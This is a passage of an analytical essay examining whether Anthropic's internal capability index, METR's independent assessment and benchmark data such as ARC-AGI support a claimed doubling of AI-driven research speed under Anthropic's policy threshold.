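METR's conclusion also covers only well-defined tasks. In METR's pre-release tests, Mythos 5.1 did especially well on a contest to speed up the training of a small language model, a task that gives constant, objective feedback. METR thought Anthropic might have trained its models for tasks like this. The model was still below expert level on open-ended research and conceptual arguments, which require more judgement. The AECI could therefore be rising twice as fast while research judgement improves more slowly.

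Under its agreement with METR, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published text. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could still share its main conclusions and say where they depended on redacted material. According to METR, much of this material had several plausible interpretations, and both METR and Anthropic's researchers were quite uncertain about it.

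The redactions include METR's reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI. Readers have a chart they can use to argue about the slope ratio, but they have to rely on METR's judgement about the cause.

In its public risk report of August, Anthropic described the speedup of its research from AI as significant but less than a doubling. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered a higher figure plausible, but thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early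 warning threshold.

### Whether a doubling crosses the threshold

Suppose the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI caused 80% of the increase. AI by itself would have raised the pace to only 1.8. That increase falls just short if the policy requires AI alone to double the pace, as Anthropic's phrase "AI-attributable 2× acceleration" suggests. Cotra instead reads the July 2026 version of the policy as requiring that overall progress be twice as fast as its fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and that AI be a plausible cause. Cotra concludes that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

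Staff surveys provide a check that doesn't depend on benchmarks. Cotra argues that AI must speed up researchers by much more than a factor of two to double overall progress, because experiments also need computing power and new ideas get harder to find. Cotra roughly estimates the required speedup at a factor of 10, and Anthropic's staff informally report about 12.

The agreement depends on the required factor, which is very uncertain. In April, when staff reported a factor of about 4, Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take a factor roughly ten times as large, or about 40. If that was right, a factor of 12 is far too small, and the surveys contradict the doubling that they support on Cotra's assumptions. METR also suspected that the April reports were too high.

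### A jump with a smaller change of slope

The forum user dprkay (2026) proposed another reading of METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform*. In this reading, the trend jumps upward at Mythos Preview and then continues at 1.63 times its earlier slope. The fit leaves out the mid-sized Sonnet models. The factor is 1.69 if the change of slope starts ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, to allow researchers time to benefit from it.

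METR had argued that the change was not just a jump, because the unreleased models' scores rise more steeply than the old trend. dprkay accepts this argument. They still disagree about whether the slope nearly doubled, or whether there was a jump followed by a slope about two-thirds steeper than before.

AECI scores can't soon show whether progress sped up by a factor of 1.63 or 1.9. If the old rate was about 15.5 points a year, a factor of 1.63 gives 25 points a year, whereas METR's line rises by about 29, a factor of 1.9. Lines starting from the same score would be only 4 points apart after a year, less than half the width of the interval for Mythos 5.1. The difference still matters for Anthropic's policy, because 1.63 is clearly less than a doubling, while 1.9 is close to it.

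A jump also better explains why Opus 4.7 was clearly weaker than Mythos Preview despite coming out later. If better research methods had produced the whole gain, Opus 4.7 should have benefited too, unless Anthropic gave it much less training compute.

The recent trend for the Opus models alone is 34.8 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos models. These trends can't both last, since the Opus models would soon overtake the larger Mythos models. dprkay suspects that the Opus models are partly catching up by learning from Mythos outputs. A slope estimated from both families together would include some of this catching up.

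dprkay's own guess is that Anthropic is now progressing about twice as fast as before, but that for much of 2026 the factor was closer to 1.5. The post also allows that the apparent bends may be noise, and that an index may tend to form straight lines because benchmark makers and AI developers keep reacting to each other.

### What the evidence supports for ranking

ARC Prize has tested several models that also have published AECI values. The first AECI value in this table is a reading from Anthropic's April chart and has the anchor error described above. The others come from the September fit. For Fable and Mythos, which are versions of the same model, the AECI value is for Mythos and the ARC scores are for Fable.

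| Model | AECI | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 153 (read off a plot) | | | 0.50% |
| Claude Fable 5 / Mythos 5 | 159.46 | 98.5% | 89.2% | |
| Claude Opus 5 | 160.73 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 / Mythos 5.1 | 161.98 | 97.5% | 90% | |

Both measures put Opus 4.6 well below Opus 5, so the table supports the AECI's ranking of models released some months apart, though this is only one pair. The table gives almost no evidence about the order of the other three. On ARC-AGI-2, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 swap places, which gives a rank correlation of 0.5. But with three models and no ties, the only possible values are 1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1, and a difference of 0.4 percentage points could easily be chance. ARC-AGI-1 is saturated, so it helps little in ordering them.

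Anthropic also uses CoBench, a measure closer to its own work, which places a model in a past version of the company's systems and asks it to find the causes of real problems that engineers solved. Opus 5 came first, Mythos 5.1 slightly behind and Mythos 5 third, the same order as on ARC-AGI-2. Anthropic suspects that Opus 5's lead is an artefact, because Mythos 5.1 tended to stop investigating sooner and staff found Mythos 5.1 somewhat more useful in practice. Given the AECI's wide intervals, the order of these three models is not established.

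### What it supports for gaps

The evidence for the size of gaps is weaker. From Opus 4.6 to Opus 5, the score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.50% to 30.16%, or by 4.5 in log-odds (natural log). The AECI gap is about 8 points from the table, or about 5 after correcting the anchor. For that gap to match the rise in score, ARC-AGI-3 would need a slope of 0.6 to 0.9, three to four times that of ARC-AGI-1. ARC-AGI-3 does have a steep slope, because its scoring squares the efficiency of play. But Opus 5 may also have had practice with similar games, so the mismatch doesn't show that the AECI gap is too small.

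The largest gap in the series, from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, has little outside support beyond METR's imprecise time horizon. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* mentions that Ramez Naam converted the value for Mythos Preview to the public ECI scale and got a less impressive gain. However, Naam used a Claude model for the conversion, and at least one other value in the result didn't match Epoch AI's. The essay also raises the possibility that Anthropic optimises its models more for its internal benchmarks than for public ones, which would widen the gap on the AECI without a matching gain elsewhere.

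### What it supports for the pace of progress

ARC-AGI can't confirm the slope ratio. Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2 in November 2025, and Opus 5 scored 90.4% eight months later. On the logistic scale that is a rise of 2.75, or about 4.1 a year. To convert it to index points, one has to divide by the benchmark's slope:

| Assumed slope of ARC-AGI-2 | Points a year |
|---|---|
| 0.27 | 15 |
| 0.21 (the slope of ARC-AGI-1) | 20 |
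| 0.14 | 30 |

The same two scores therefore fit the AECI's old rate, its new rate or a rate in between. An evaluator would first have to estimate the slope from other models, and would also need Claude models from before Opus 4.5 whose scores are not close to zero.

The AECI data support an acceleration of uncertain size. METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 excludes a slowdown, and the unreleased models make it unlikely that a jump alone explains the result. But if the scale overstated gains at the level of the newest models by a quarter, a measured ratio of 1.9 would correspond to a true ratio of about 1.5. An error of that size is possible because the internal and public tests are only weakly linked, and the published intervals for individual models don't rule it out.

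METR is independent and saw other internal data that could have contradicted the AECI, which is a reason to take its estimate more seriously than the chart alone would justify. Anthropic could make the chart easier to check, without revealing any test questions, by publishing each benchmark's fitted difficulty and slope along with the scores of its released models. Outsiders could then refit the index without the internal tests and see how much of the acceleration remained.
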